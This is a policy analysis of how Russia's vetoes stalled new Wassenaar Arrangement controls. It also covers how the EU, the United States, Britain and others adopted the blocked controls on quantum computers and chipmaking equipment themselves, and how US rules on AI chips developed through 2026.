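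The European Commission became more direct about Russia's role over time. Its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) said only that Russia "is reported" to be hampering new controls. Twenty-six of the EU's 27 governments belong to the Arrangement and had presumably watched the events in question, but the Commission is not a member, and its main source was public Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official. The explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) blamed the small number of changes in 2024 on "the behaviour of Russia", without attributing the claim to others. That accusation is official, but it covers several regimes and does not name an item.

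Bromley and colleagues at SIPRI give the most explicit account of 2025, writing that members could not agree on several additions "due to a Russian veto". In June 2026, SIPRI reported that members had discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing in Vienna, and that some members then controlled them on their own.

Russia very likely vetoed several proposals, almost certainly including controls on quantum technology. The evidence that it blocked controls on chipmaking equipment is good but less direct. The evidence for additive manufacturing is weaker still, since no public official statement links Russia by name to that proposal. It is also unclear whether Russia was always the only objector, since the Commission blamed "certain members" in the White Paper's introduction. Under the consensus rule, once one government says it will object, others with doubts can stay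 quiet and let it take the blame.

### A regime without Russia

Russia belongs to all four regimes except the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. If Russia were the main obstacle, the Australia Group should have done better than the other three after 2022. The table compares all four over the first two years of the war, using Brockmann's survey for 2022 and Brockmann and Héau's for 2023.

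| Regime | List changes | Public statement after the plenary | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group (without Russia) | Four marine toxins and one precursor chemical added; cholera toxin removed | Chair's statement in both years; condemned Russia in 2022 | Always Australia |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Small changes and clarifications | No agreed statement in either year | Brazil from 2023, with no apparent agreement on a successor |
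| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Small technical changes; new controls related to heavy-water production | No agreed statement in either year | Brazil from 2023 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Several new entries and many revisions | Chair's statement in both years, without criticism of Russia | A new country each year |

The control lists show little sign of a Russian effect. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, made changes about as modest as those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where Russia could have blocked any of them. The Australia Group did not achieve much before the war either. In 2021 it cancelled its plenary for the second year running and adopted one minor change, on software for machines that make DNA and similar molecules. It has admitted no new members since India in 2018, so its membership has stalled for almost as long as Wassenaar's.

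The difference is much larger in public statements. In June 2026 the Australia Group (2026) expressed concern about alleged Russian involvement in the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It deplored the use of riot control agents as a weapon against Ukraine and said the activities of Russia, Iran and North Korea worried its members. It also updated its control lists. No regime that needs Russia's consent could issue such a statement. Wassenaar avoids the problem by having its chair issue the statement, so members do not have to agree on the wording. The missile and nuclear regimes had relied on agreed statements and could not produce one after the invasion.

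Russia's objections to chairs have also been selective. According to the surveys, Russia found only a very small number of countries acceptable. Brazil ended up chairing the missile and nuclear regimes at the same time, although other states had volunteered. But Wassenaar's members agreed on Italy for 2024 and Japan for 2025, and both countries restrict exports to Russia. The Netherlands, which had announced the proposal on chipmaking equipment, has chaired the Experts Group since January 2025.

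This comparison cannot isolate Russia's effect, because the Australia Group differs from the other regimes in more than membership. Its chair never changes, so it would have no dispute over chairs even if Russia joined. Agreeing on controls is also easier for the group, because treaties already ban the weapons concerned and it has never had to decide whether to control quantum computers.

Ukraine also belongs to the other three regimes. A statement mild enough for Russia might have been unacceptable to Ukraine and its supporters, so Russia may not have been alone in preventing an agreed text. Russia chaired the missile regime when it invaded, and some of the disruption there came from most other members' understandable refusal to keep working with it. A country can weaken a regime without casting a veto if the other members no longer want to cooperate with it.

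### Other reasons for slow agreement

Some of these proposals would probably have failed in 2022 even if Russia had supported them. Brockmann, citing an October 2022 presentation by the Arrangement's Secretariat, wrote that controls on quantum technologies and additive manufacturing would probably take longer "irrespective of the geopolitical situation". Members had been discussing emerging technologies for several years, and even allies had struggled to agree on what to measure in the 2004 dispute over thermal cameras.

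The year before the invasion is not a good baseline either. The pandemic had stopped members from holding a plenary in 2021, and the changes Brockmann lists for that year are mostly relaxations. Any comparison of 2021 with 2025 would have to account for the pandemic as well as the war.

Slow technical work explains less of the delay each year. By May 2025 all EU governments had accepted commitments to control further items, which required agreed definitions. For those items at least, the main difficulty from then on was getting the remaining members to consent. Some members other than Russia may have had commercial reasons to hesitate, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them would have refused.

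The United States has also become somewhat less involved in the Arrangement. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments", according to SIPRI. SIPRI describes the United States as a leading member of the export control regimes "until recently". The timing was bad for the Arrangement because governments share their proposals in early March and the experts meet soon afterwards.

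This cannot explain the failures of 2022 to 2024. It may have contributed to the lack of new controls in 2025, because the United States had sponsored some of the most ambitious proposals and few other countries have as many specialists to defend a technical text. But the SIPRI researchers attribute that year's failed additions to the Russian veto and do not report that any proposal failed because American officials were absent.

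The United States could do more lasting damage by making its own proposals less credible. SIPRI notes that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. A government that lifts a control in exchange for a trade concession will find it harder to persuade other members that its next proposal is meant to serve their common security.

### Russia's position

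Russia does not appear to have explained these vetoes in public, but its actions suggest that it accepts export controls when they suit it. On 25 March 2026 the Russian government published Resolution No. 317, which extended its national list of dual-use items that need an export licence, according to Global Trade Alert's *Russia* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures. The extension took effect on 23 June and applies to all exporters. It may write changes agreed in the regimes into Russian law, or add items that Russia chose itself. Either would fit the view Russia recorded when it joined Wassenaar, that the list is a reference from which each government selects.

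Russia has been similarly selective at the United Nations. In 2024 it supported keeping the arms embargo on Sudan's Darfur region, Bromley and colleagues report, but it vetoed further work by the experts who monitored the embargo on North Korea, which Russia was violating.

Russia likely vetoed additions partly because the control lists are now used to restrict trade with it. The states that limited exports to Russia after the invasion, 39 by SIPRI's count, based their restrictions partly on the regimes' lists. Each new Wassenaar entry could therefore become another item that Russia cannot easily buy. But this motive alone would have given Russia reason to veto every addition, and it accepted the controls on submarine motors and alloy powder technology.

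Russia's dependence on China for electronics may partly explain the pattern. The United States restricts sales of quantum and semiconductor technology to China, and by blocking these controls, Russia denies the American policy the approval of a broad international group. This is only an inference from the choice of items, but it fits them better than the other explanations. Commercial interest is a weak explanation because Russia is not a significant exporter of quantum computers or advanced chipmaking equipment, so a control would cost its firms little.

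### What a seat gives Russia besides a veto

Membership gives Russia some standing, which was most visible in the missile regime. The regime's Russian chair made an official outreach visit to Belarus on 2 and 3 March 2022, within a week of the invasion. The chair also visited the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan later that year, largely without the officials from other countries who normally take part.

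Russia also receives the other members' denial notifications. Suppose Japan refuses to sell a laser on the Sensitive List to a trading company in Hong Kong because it suspects the company supplies Russian arms makers. If Japan reports the refusal in full, Russia learns that the company is under suspicion and can switch to another. Japan can avoid this by deciding that the refusal is not relevant to the Arrangement's purposes, but then the other 40 members do not hear about the company either.

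There is no public evidence that Russia has used refusal notices in this way. But the possibility gives other members a reason to report less, which would weaken the exchange for everyone. Members can still warn each other privately, but then each government has to guess which countries the buyer will try next.

Proposals for new controls contain another kind of information, because the sponsor has to justify them. The 2007 proposal on fibre lasers explained their military use, and a proposal on chipmaking equipment would show Russia which machines the sponsor considers most important and where it would set the threshold.

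Russia would also learn what a proposal contains well before any control took effect, in the EU's case more than a year and a half before. That is enough time for a buyer to stock up. The warning is less useful to Russia for goods the coalition already refuses to sell it, but Russia could pass it on to China, which is not a member. Sponsors can protect themselves by leaving out sensitive details, but this weakens their case to the members whose support they need.

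## Adopting blocked controls without Russia

A Russian veto keeps an item off the Wassenaar list, but any other member can still control that item under its own law. Since 2023 many members have controlled the same items, often in the same wording, a practice known as "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS reports that American and EU officials discussed it at a January 2024 meeting of their Trade and Technology Council, both as a way to exclude Russia and as a way to continue without its agreement. They reached no conclusion about excluding Russia, but by the end of 2025 at least 32 of the other 41 members had adopted some of the blocked controls.

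### One quantum computer on three lists

The control on quantum computers is the easiest to trace from country to country. These machines calculate with qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and they are useful only if error rates are low. The control is therefore based on both the number of working qubits and the error rate of the C-NOT gate, a basic operation on two qubits.

| Working qubits | Needs a licence if the C-NOT error rate is no higher than |
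|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) published the American version, it explained that the control uses both the number of qubits and their error rate because neither measure is enough alone. The number of qubits shows how well engineers can build and connect the parts, and the error rate shows how good the qubits are. A small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a larger one with poor qubits. The error limit loosens as the number of qubits rises because larger machines can tolerate more errors.

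A machine with 150 qubits and an error rate of 0.05% therefore needs a licence, but one with 50 qubits and the same error rate does not, and neither does any machine with 33 qubits. The control also leaves out annealing machines, a different type of quantum computer.

Britain put these eight steps into its *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* in March 2024. The United States adopted the same numbers that September, and the EU followed in November 2025 with the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The notes also match almost word for word, including one about machines that create their qubits from light and then discard them, so the three governments must have worked from a common draft, probably one that members had discussed in Vienna.

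The table below shows when governments adopted controls on quantum computers, mostly using CSIS's timeline. Some dates mark publication and others entry into force.

| Date | Government |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Spain |
| 2 February 2024 | France |
| 11 March 2024 | Britain |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy |
| 6 September 2024 | United States |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan |
| 15 November 2025 | European Union |

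American proposals on quantum technology failed at the Vienna plenary in November 2023, which probably delayed EU-wide controls on quantum computers by about a year. The EU took eleven months to apply the changes that Wassenaar members agreed on in December 2024. At the same pace, it would have controlled quantum computers by late 2024 if the proposals had passed.

### The American licence exception

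The American rule of 6 September 2024 did more than add items to a list. It also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which rewards countries that adopt equivalent controls. An American firm that wants to export the 150-qubit machine goes through these steps:

1. It finds the machine on the US control list, under entry 4A906. The 9 in the middle marks a plurilateral control, which some willing states adopt in parallel and a whole regime does not.
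2. It notes that the entry requires a licence for every destination in the world, including close allies.
3. It checks a table on the Bureau's website that shows which countries are eligible for which items. If the buyer's country is eligible for quantum computers, the firm can ship without applying for a licence.
4. If the country is not eligible, the firm normally has to apply. Officials start from a presumption of approval for most Wassenaar members and a presumption of denial for countries such as China and Russia. They decide case by case for the rest.

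A country becomes eligible when it has controls in force with technical parameters that "substantially align" with the American ones. The Bureau alone decides this, item by item. A country that controls quantum computers but not metal 3D printers would get the exception only for the computers.

The exception covers 24 entries or parts of entries on the US list. These include quantum computers and their cooling systems, certain machines for etching chips, masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and know-how for jet engine coatings. They also include know-how for making gate-all-around transistors, a newer design that makes advanced chips faster and more efficient.

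Fortune (2024) reported that Japan and the Netherlands were among the countries with similar measures, and that the United States expected others to follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security can quickly add countries to its list of eligible destinations. Its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) records that it added Denmark, Finland and Japan on 17 September 2024. Japan had expanded its own controls only nine days earlier. By late 2024 CSIS counted eleven eligible countries: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia.

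Eligibility saves time for buyers as well as sellers. The exception also covers re-exports, so a laboratory can send an American machine to a laboratory in another country without applying for a US license if both countries are eligible for that item. Each additional eligible country therefore makes the exception more useful to the others.

For most Wassenaar members, though, the reward is modest. A member that adopts none of the controls can still expect the United States to approve most of its purchases, so it mainly faces delays. Avoiding those delays may not persuade a government to adopt controls that would lose its firms sales to China. Eligibility does not remove every American restriction either. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2024) warned that foreign investors in American firms that make these items might still have to notify the US government, even if their own country was eligible.

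Partners also face an implied threat. CSIS suggests that the United States may go back to extending its own rules to them if they do not adopt equivalent controls. The main US tool for doing so is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

The exception leaves out AI chips, which the United States controls through separate entries, so it was not offering other suppliers this bargain for the most important AI hardware. Britain's March 2024 order covered both AI chips and quantum computers, but only the controls on quantum computers could make Britain eligible for the exception.

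### How the EU added the blocked items

The EU has a common control list but no single licensing authority, so national governments issue the licences. Article 9 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's main law on dual-use exports, also lets a government control items that are not on the common list. Hogan Lovells names seven countries that did so for emerging technologies: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden.

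These national lists left a gap, because goods move freely within the EU. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out that a firm could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that might not, and export it from there. Under Article 10, a government can require a licence for an item on another member state's list, but it does not have to.

The Commission can close such a gap by adding the item to the common list through a delegated act under Article 17, but only in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the export control regimes or through treaties. The Commission's White Paper of January 2024 suggested that this power might also cover items that most regime members wanted to control but a few had blocked, according to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). In May 2024, EU ministers discussed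 another option, a new law allowing temporary additions to the list, and called for further analysis.

On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had "all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments" to control additional items. The Commission used its existing power to adopt Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September. The European Parliament and the Council did not object, and the new list took effect on 15 November.

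The blocked items have their own numbers, the 500 series, so an exporter can tell that these controls do not come from a regime's list. Entry 4A506 covers quantum computers, and 4A507 covers computers that contain certain advanced chips. Entry 3B501 covers chipmaking equipment, including the best lithography machines from the generation before extreme ultraviolet, if they align successive layers to within 1.5 nanometres.

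Governments then began to update their national lists. On 24 November the Netherlands published changes to its own controls, backdated to the day the EU list took effect. Britain adopted similar 500-series entries, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. Baker McKenzie dates the British changes to 16 December 2025. Some EU members still had national lists, and in July 2026 the Commission published a new compilation of them, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

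The Commission used the same route again in 2026 with Regulation 2026/2288, which was published on 19 November and took effect the next day. The software company AEB reports in *Check your material master* that the regulation extended the 500-series entry on chipmaking equipment to machines for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and for cleaning single wafers. It also added integrated circuits, power switches and a type of position sensor to the entry on electronics. Since the 500 series grew in its second year, it was more than a one-off response to the backlog in Vienna.

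### Is a blocked commitment still a commitment?

An exporter refused a licence for a quantum computer could argue in court that the Commission exceeded its powers by acting on the member states' declaration of May 2025. Article 17 lets the Commission copy only existing commitments into EU law. On this view, the declaration was only a promise among the member states, and a control that Russia blocked never became a Wassenaar commitment because the Arrangement decides by consensus.

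The Commission's answer is brief and mostly implied by the regulation's reference to the declaration. Article 17 requires commitments that the member states have accepted, but it does not explicitly require the regime to have adopted them. A government can accept a proposed control as a member of the Arrangement and carry it out, even if another member refuses.

The way the Arrangement works gives this reading some support. Its commitments are only political, and no rule prevents a member from controlling more than the list requires. If every member except Russia accepts a text, it is reasonable to say that only those members have committed to it.

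Critics can also object to the wording of the regulation. It states that decisions on the items are taken "within the framework of internationally agreed dual-use controls", which is an odd description of controls that the regimes did not agree on. Cyprus joined the other EU governments in accepting the commitments, but it has never belonged to the Arrangement and so could not have accepted them as a member. The word "also" in the declaration may be there to account for this.

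The Commission's reading is defensible, but a court could reasonably disagree. The Parliament and the Council have let two such updates pass, which shows political support but does not settle what Article 17 means. If the courts struck down the 500 series, governments could put the items back on their national lists, but controls would again differ between member states.

The United States avoided this problem because its law lets it adopt new controls without a regime's consent. The Bureau normally justifies controls from the Wassenaar list on national security grounds. It added regional stability as a second ground for the September 2024 items because no regime had agreed on them. American law also requires the government to try to add the items to the relevant regime's list, so the plurilateral controls are formally a step towards a Wassenaar decision rather than a replacement for one.

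### Who has adopted the controls

| Wassenaar members other than Russia | Number |
|---|---|
| Covered by the EU list: every EU member except Cyprus | 26 |
| Own controls: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway, United States | 6 |
| Not covered by the EU list or CSIS's 2024 timeline: Argentina, India, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine | 9 |

The first two rows total 32 states, or 78% of the 41 members. These states have adopted at least some of the blocked controls, but their national lists do not all cover the same items. The count is a minimum because CSIS's timeline ends in October 2024, and some of the remaining nine may have acted since.

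The EU list accounts for most of the total because 26 members adopted the same text on the same day through one regulation. Without the list, only members with their own national controls would count, and many smaller EU countries had none.

Switzerland has strong reasons to follow. It trades heavily with the EU, and Swiss firms make qubit-control electronics, which the quantum entry also covers. If Switzerland did not control these electronics, a buyer refused by a German supplier could try a Swiss one.

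India and Turkey are harder to predict. Both stayed out of the coalition that restricted exports to Russia. India has a national programme to build quantum computers, so it may become a supplier as well as a buyer. If a smaller group agreed on a text without India, that could also revive India's old distrust of export control regimes.

Argentina, Mexico and South Africa are less likely to sell advanced quantum computers soon, so their absence matters less for this item. Mexico matters more for AI hardware because manufacturers assemble many AI servers there, and a country can be a gap in the controls on a product even if it doesn't design it.

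None of these countries breaks a commitment by leaving the items uncontrolled. If the Arrangement had adopted the same text, all 42 members, including India and Turkey, would have promised to control them. That promise is the main thing the other members lost through Russia's veto, although India or Turkey might have objected if Russia had not objected first.

### What the practice gains

Without the practice, each Russian veto would have left members to choose between no control and a purely national one. Most of the countries that might sell quantum computers now control them at nearly identical thresholds. A buyer who cannot get a machine from an American firm will find that French, British and Japanese firms also need a licence to sell one. Officials may still approve the sale, but they will at least review it.

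The controls can also spread beyond the members, because the 500 series is part of the same list that many other countries copy. In Panama, for example, controls that Russia kept off the Wassenaar list should now apply automatically. Governments that have to approve each update could easily leave out the 500 series because it is numbered separately.

Another advantage is that no single member can block the addition of a new item. Willing states can control it first, and others can join later. Spain acted more than two years before the EU as a whole, and several governments had controls in force before the United States did.

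### What it costs

Governments that start from the same draft can still write different laws. Chipmakers give their customers process design kits, which are software for designing chips to suit a particular factory. The British order of March 2024 exempted all such kits from its control on gate-all-around know-how. The American rule exempted them only if they did not include libraries for certain controlled chips. A kit with those libraries could therefore need a licence in the United States but not in Britain.

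The rules on quantum know-how also differ. The American and British entries of 2024 covered know-how for making the parts of a quantum computer but not the complete machine. The EU list has a general clause on know-how for all controlled computers. The Americans excluded quantum computers from their version of this clause, but the EU did not, so its text, read literally, also covers know-how for the complete machine. Exporters have to follow that text even though it may be a drafting error. Another clause separately lists know-how for the parts, which would be unnecessary if the general clause already covered it.

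American law also treats sharing know-how with a foreign employee as an export. The new rule alone might have required a licence for a Chinese engineer in California to work on controlled quantum technology. The Bureau kept strict controls on the machines but issued a general licence for sharing the know-how with such employees, and asked employers for annual reports instead. More than half of American degrees in the field go to temporary residents, and the Bureau feared that losing these workers would be "devastating".

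Such differences are hardest on small firms. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU told the Commission that smaller companies struggled with conflicting national rules. The Confederation of Finnish Industries also complained that deadlock in the Arrangement had led to more uncoordinated decisions, including within the EU.

The lack of shared information about refusals may matter more. Wassenaar members report refusals to export items on the Arrangement's list, but quantum computers are not on it. If Germany blocks the sale of one to a suspicious research institute, it must inform other EU governments, because the EU's duty to consult covers everything on the EU's common list. It has no duty to inform Japan, Britain or the United States, and neither the American rule nor the EU regulation creates one. The institute can then try a Japanese firm, and officials in Tokyo may not know about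 the German refusal.

Governments could fix this by agreeing to tell each other when they refuse export licences for the plurilateral items. This exchange might work better than the existing one, because Russia would not receive the notices. But the participants would then take on two of the main tasks of a regime, running the exchange and deciding which governments to trust with the information.

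The practice also weakens the claim that the controls serve a common international purpose. The 32 adopters are mostly European countries and American allies, which makes it easier for China to dismiss the controls as a Western attempt to hold it back. That is harder to do when 42 states, including Russia, India and South Africa, agree that an item is dangerous. The American rule looks neutral because it requires a licence for every destination, but its presumptions of approval and denial depend on which group a country is in.

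European governments have tried to limit this problem by saying that they accepted the commitments within the Arrangement. Norway argued that as many countries as possible should introduce the same controls so that buyers could not get around them. This practical argument applies to any buyer, but whether it convinces India or Turkey may depend on whether they had a say in the text.

### Proposals for a new regime

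Some researchers think willing states should found a new regime instead of working around the Arrangement. In 2022, Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, and Emily Weinstein, then at Georgetown University, proposed a regime of technologically advanced democracies. They argued that Russia's membership was only part of the problem. The existing regimes focus on weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms, while governments now also want to control technology for other reasons, such as preventing human rights abuses. Emily Benson and Catharine Mouradian of CSIS also argued for a new multilateral regime in 2023.

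Two Swedish industry associations also called for an EU export control regime separate from Wassenaar. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, made the more modest proposal that Wassenaar members implement the controls they had discussed, whether or not Russia vetoed them. CSIS reports that other experts favour smaller groups modelled on the G7 that would include important technology suppliers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands.

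SIPRI, however, finds that proposals for a new regime have won little support from governments. One reason is that Europeans worry about appearing to target China. Another is probably the success of the workaround, since governments that can control quantum computers through their own laws have less reason to spend years arguing about membership, voting rules and a secretariat. Some experts told CSIS that the American licence exception already works as a de facto multilateral regime.

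Only the United States decides which countries are eligible for the exception, and other governments have no vote on which items it covers. A future administration could remove a country from the table or abandon the exception. The EU's 500 series does not depend on the United States, but only EU governments take part in the decision. The two systems have no common body that could settle a disagreement about a threshold or a buyer.

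Japan has looked for improvements that do not require a new regime. In April 2024 its trade ministry called the export control framework "at a turning point". It proposed stronger catch-all controls, which cover unlisted goods when the buyer or use is suspicious, and closer cooperation with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. None of the three belongs to the Arrangement, so the plan would include possible transit points that a Wassenaar decision would not bind.

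The case for a new regime would become stronger if governments using the workaround ran out of common texts to adopt. So far they have drawn on years of technical discussion in Vienna, and the EU's additions of November 2026 suggest that some texts remain. But if members stop bringing their most sensitive proposals there because Russia is listening, or if American specialists stay away, governments will have to draft the next controls somewhere else.

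## Who controls AI chips and chipmaking equipment today

Few countries sell quantum computers, and the market is small, so governments gave up little trade by copying a common text into law. Controls on AI hardware put much more trade at stake. China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, which made up 39% of the main suppliers' revenue, according to US House committee figures in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* (2026). The United States has set most of the rules for this trade through its own law, and other supplier states have copied them, resisted them or negotiated exceptions.

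### The supply chain

No country makes advanced AI chips by itself. Engineers design the circuit with specialised software. A foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, produces it with lithography machines and other equipment. A packaging company then joins the chip to stacks of very fast memory. Market shares change every quarter, so the table gives rough positions.

| Step | Leading firms | Position | States in the Arrangement | States outside it |
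|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Huawei | American firms design most AI chips sold outside China | United States | China |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | These three supply most of the market | United States, Germany | – |
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Netherlands, Japan | – |
| Other equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | These four lead in etching, deposition and inspection | United States, Japan | – |
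| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | TSMC makes most advanced AI chips | South Korea, United States | Taiwan, China |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | These three make nearly all of it | South Korea, United States | – |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | TSMC packages most advanced AI chips | United States | Taiwan |

Russia can veto decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although none of the firms in the table is Russian. Taiwan, which has the most important foundry, TSMC, is not a member. It is unlikely to become one, because admission needs every member's consent and most members do not recognise it as a state. Adding AI chips to the Arrangement's control list would therefore require Russia's agreement but would not bind Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips. Taiwan could still copy the control, as it already does with much of the list.

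### The foreign direct product rule

The United States can restrict chips from Taiwan because it claims authority over goods made with American technology. In COCOM's time, it required permission to re-export certain American goods. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that may contain no American parts. A product anywhere in the world can fall under US jurisdiction if its maker used American technology, software or equipment, which are present throughout the chip industry (CNAS, 2026).

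Suppose a South Korean company designs an AI chip with American software. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, partly with American etching tools, and a cloud company in Shenzhen orders 1,000 of them. To find out whether the sale needs an American licence, the South Korean company would go through these steps:

1. It calculates the chip's TPP, the US measure of AI chip speed. The result is 8,000, well above the main American threshold of 4,800, so the chip matches an entry on the US control list.
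2. It checks how the chip came into being. The design software is American and so is some of the factory's equipment. Either can be enough to bring the chip under US rules.
3. It looks up the destination and the buyer. China requires a licence, so the company has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security in Washington before TSMC ships the chips.

Selling the chip to a German university would not normally require a licence, although the chip would still be under US jurisdiction. The Munich branch of a Shenzhen company would need one because its parent is headquartered in China. The Bureau introduced this headquarters test in November 2023 and confirmed in May 2026 that it still applies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

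TSMC cannot rely on the designer's description of the chip alone. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security has told foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome this presumption in several ways, such as by showing that the Bureau has approved the designer (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The US foreign direct product rule can block a sale of chips made abroad with American technology, even if no American company is involved and Taiwan and South Korea may not object to the sale. The rule works because TSMC needs American tools, spare parts and software to serve all its other customers too. A foundry that broke the rule would risk fines and losing those supplies. The rule wouldn't cover a factory that used no American technology, so Chinese chipmakers have a reason to replace American tools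 even with worse ones.

### American controls from 2022 to 2024

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, and restricted some work by Americans. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), the controls included new foreign direct product rules and applied to China and other highly controlled countries. Nvidia and AMD had already received notices in late August limiting some of their exports.

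The 2022 US control covered a chip only if it was fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and kept selling them to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that test with total processing performance (TPP) and a measure of speed per area. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it also responded to public comments on the first rule. The changes took effect on 17 November and kept the licence requirement for all of China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

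The United States needed the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan to stop China from buying comparable equipment elsewhere. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Dutch government followed in September with controls on ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet, and extended them to somewhat older DUV models a year later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

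According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, both governments acted partly under American pressure and tried to avoid Chinese retaliation. The Dutch controls of 2023 covered machines that Wassenaar members had not agreed to list, and Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation permits such national controls. CSIS's claim that neither government can control items outside the Wassenaar list is therefore too strong. The real constraint is political, because a government's own firms lose sales if it acts first.

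The Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024. It exempted equipment exported from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, and left those governments to apply their own controls. The bargain resembled the American licence exception for quantum computers, and in both cases Washington alone decided which partners qualified.

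### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate access to AI chips worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, required authorisation for exports to most countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. It sorted countries into tiers and created programmes that let approved data-centre operators import chips if they met security and reporting conditions. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models.

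The Biden administration placed few limits on eighteen close partners, including Taiwan, but capped how much computing power countries in the middle tier could import. That tier included India, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so Taiwan got better terms than several states that had belonged to the Arrangement since the 1990s. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, since only ten EU countries were in the top one.

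Industry and foreign partners protested. In May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters had to work out which parts still reflected American policy.

The Trump administration also began to let some chips into China. After a dispute over the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, the administration turned to the much faster H200. The H200 does arithmetic as quickly as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the American threshold. In January 2026 the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

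The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters must show that Chinese orders will not use up production capacity needed for American ones. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

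This cap protects American customers from shortages, but it does not keep China's computing power below a fixed level, because the permitted amount grows with American demand. Other supplier states had no vote on the change, although many had restricted their own firms' sales to China at Washington's request.

The rules for affiliated companies have been just as changeable. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025). It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foreign Tech Availability Rules*.

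### The November 2026 rule

The United States tightened its policy again with an interim rule, effective 19 November 2026, that restricts renting out computing power over the internet. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that such rentals were not exports, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Unusually for a technical export rule, officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

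An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That is about 760 H100 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 220 of the newer B300s, far fewer than a large AI data centre contains.

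Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because linked data centres count together. They may also need a licence if they start serving Chinese companies years after they bought the chips. Operators that served Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. The control does not cover computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. This exception will be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model at other times.

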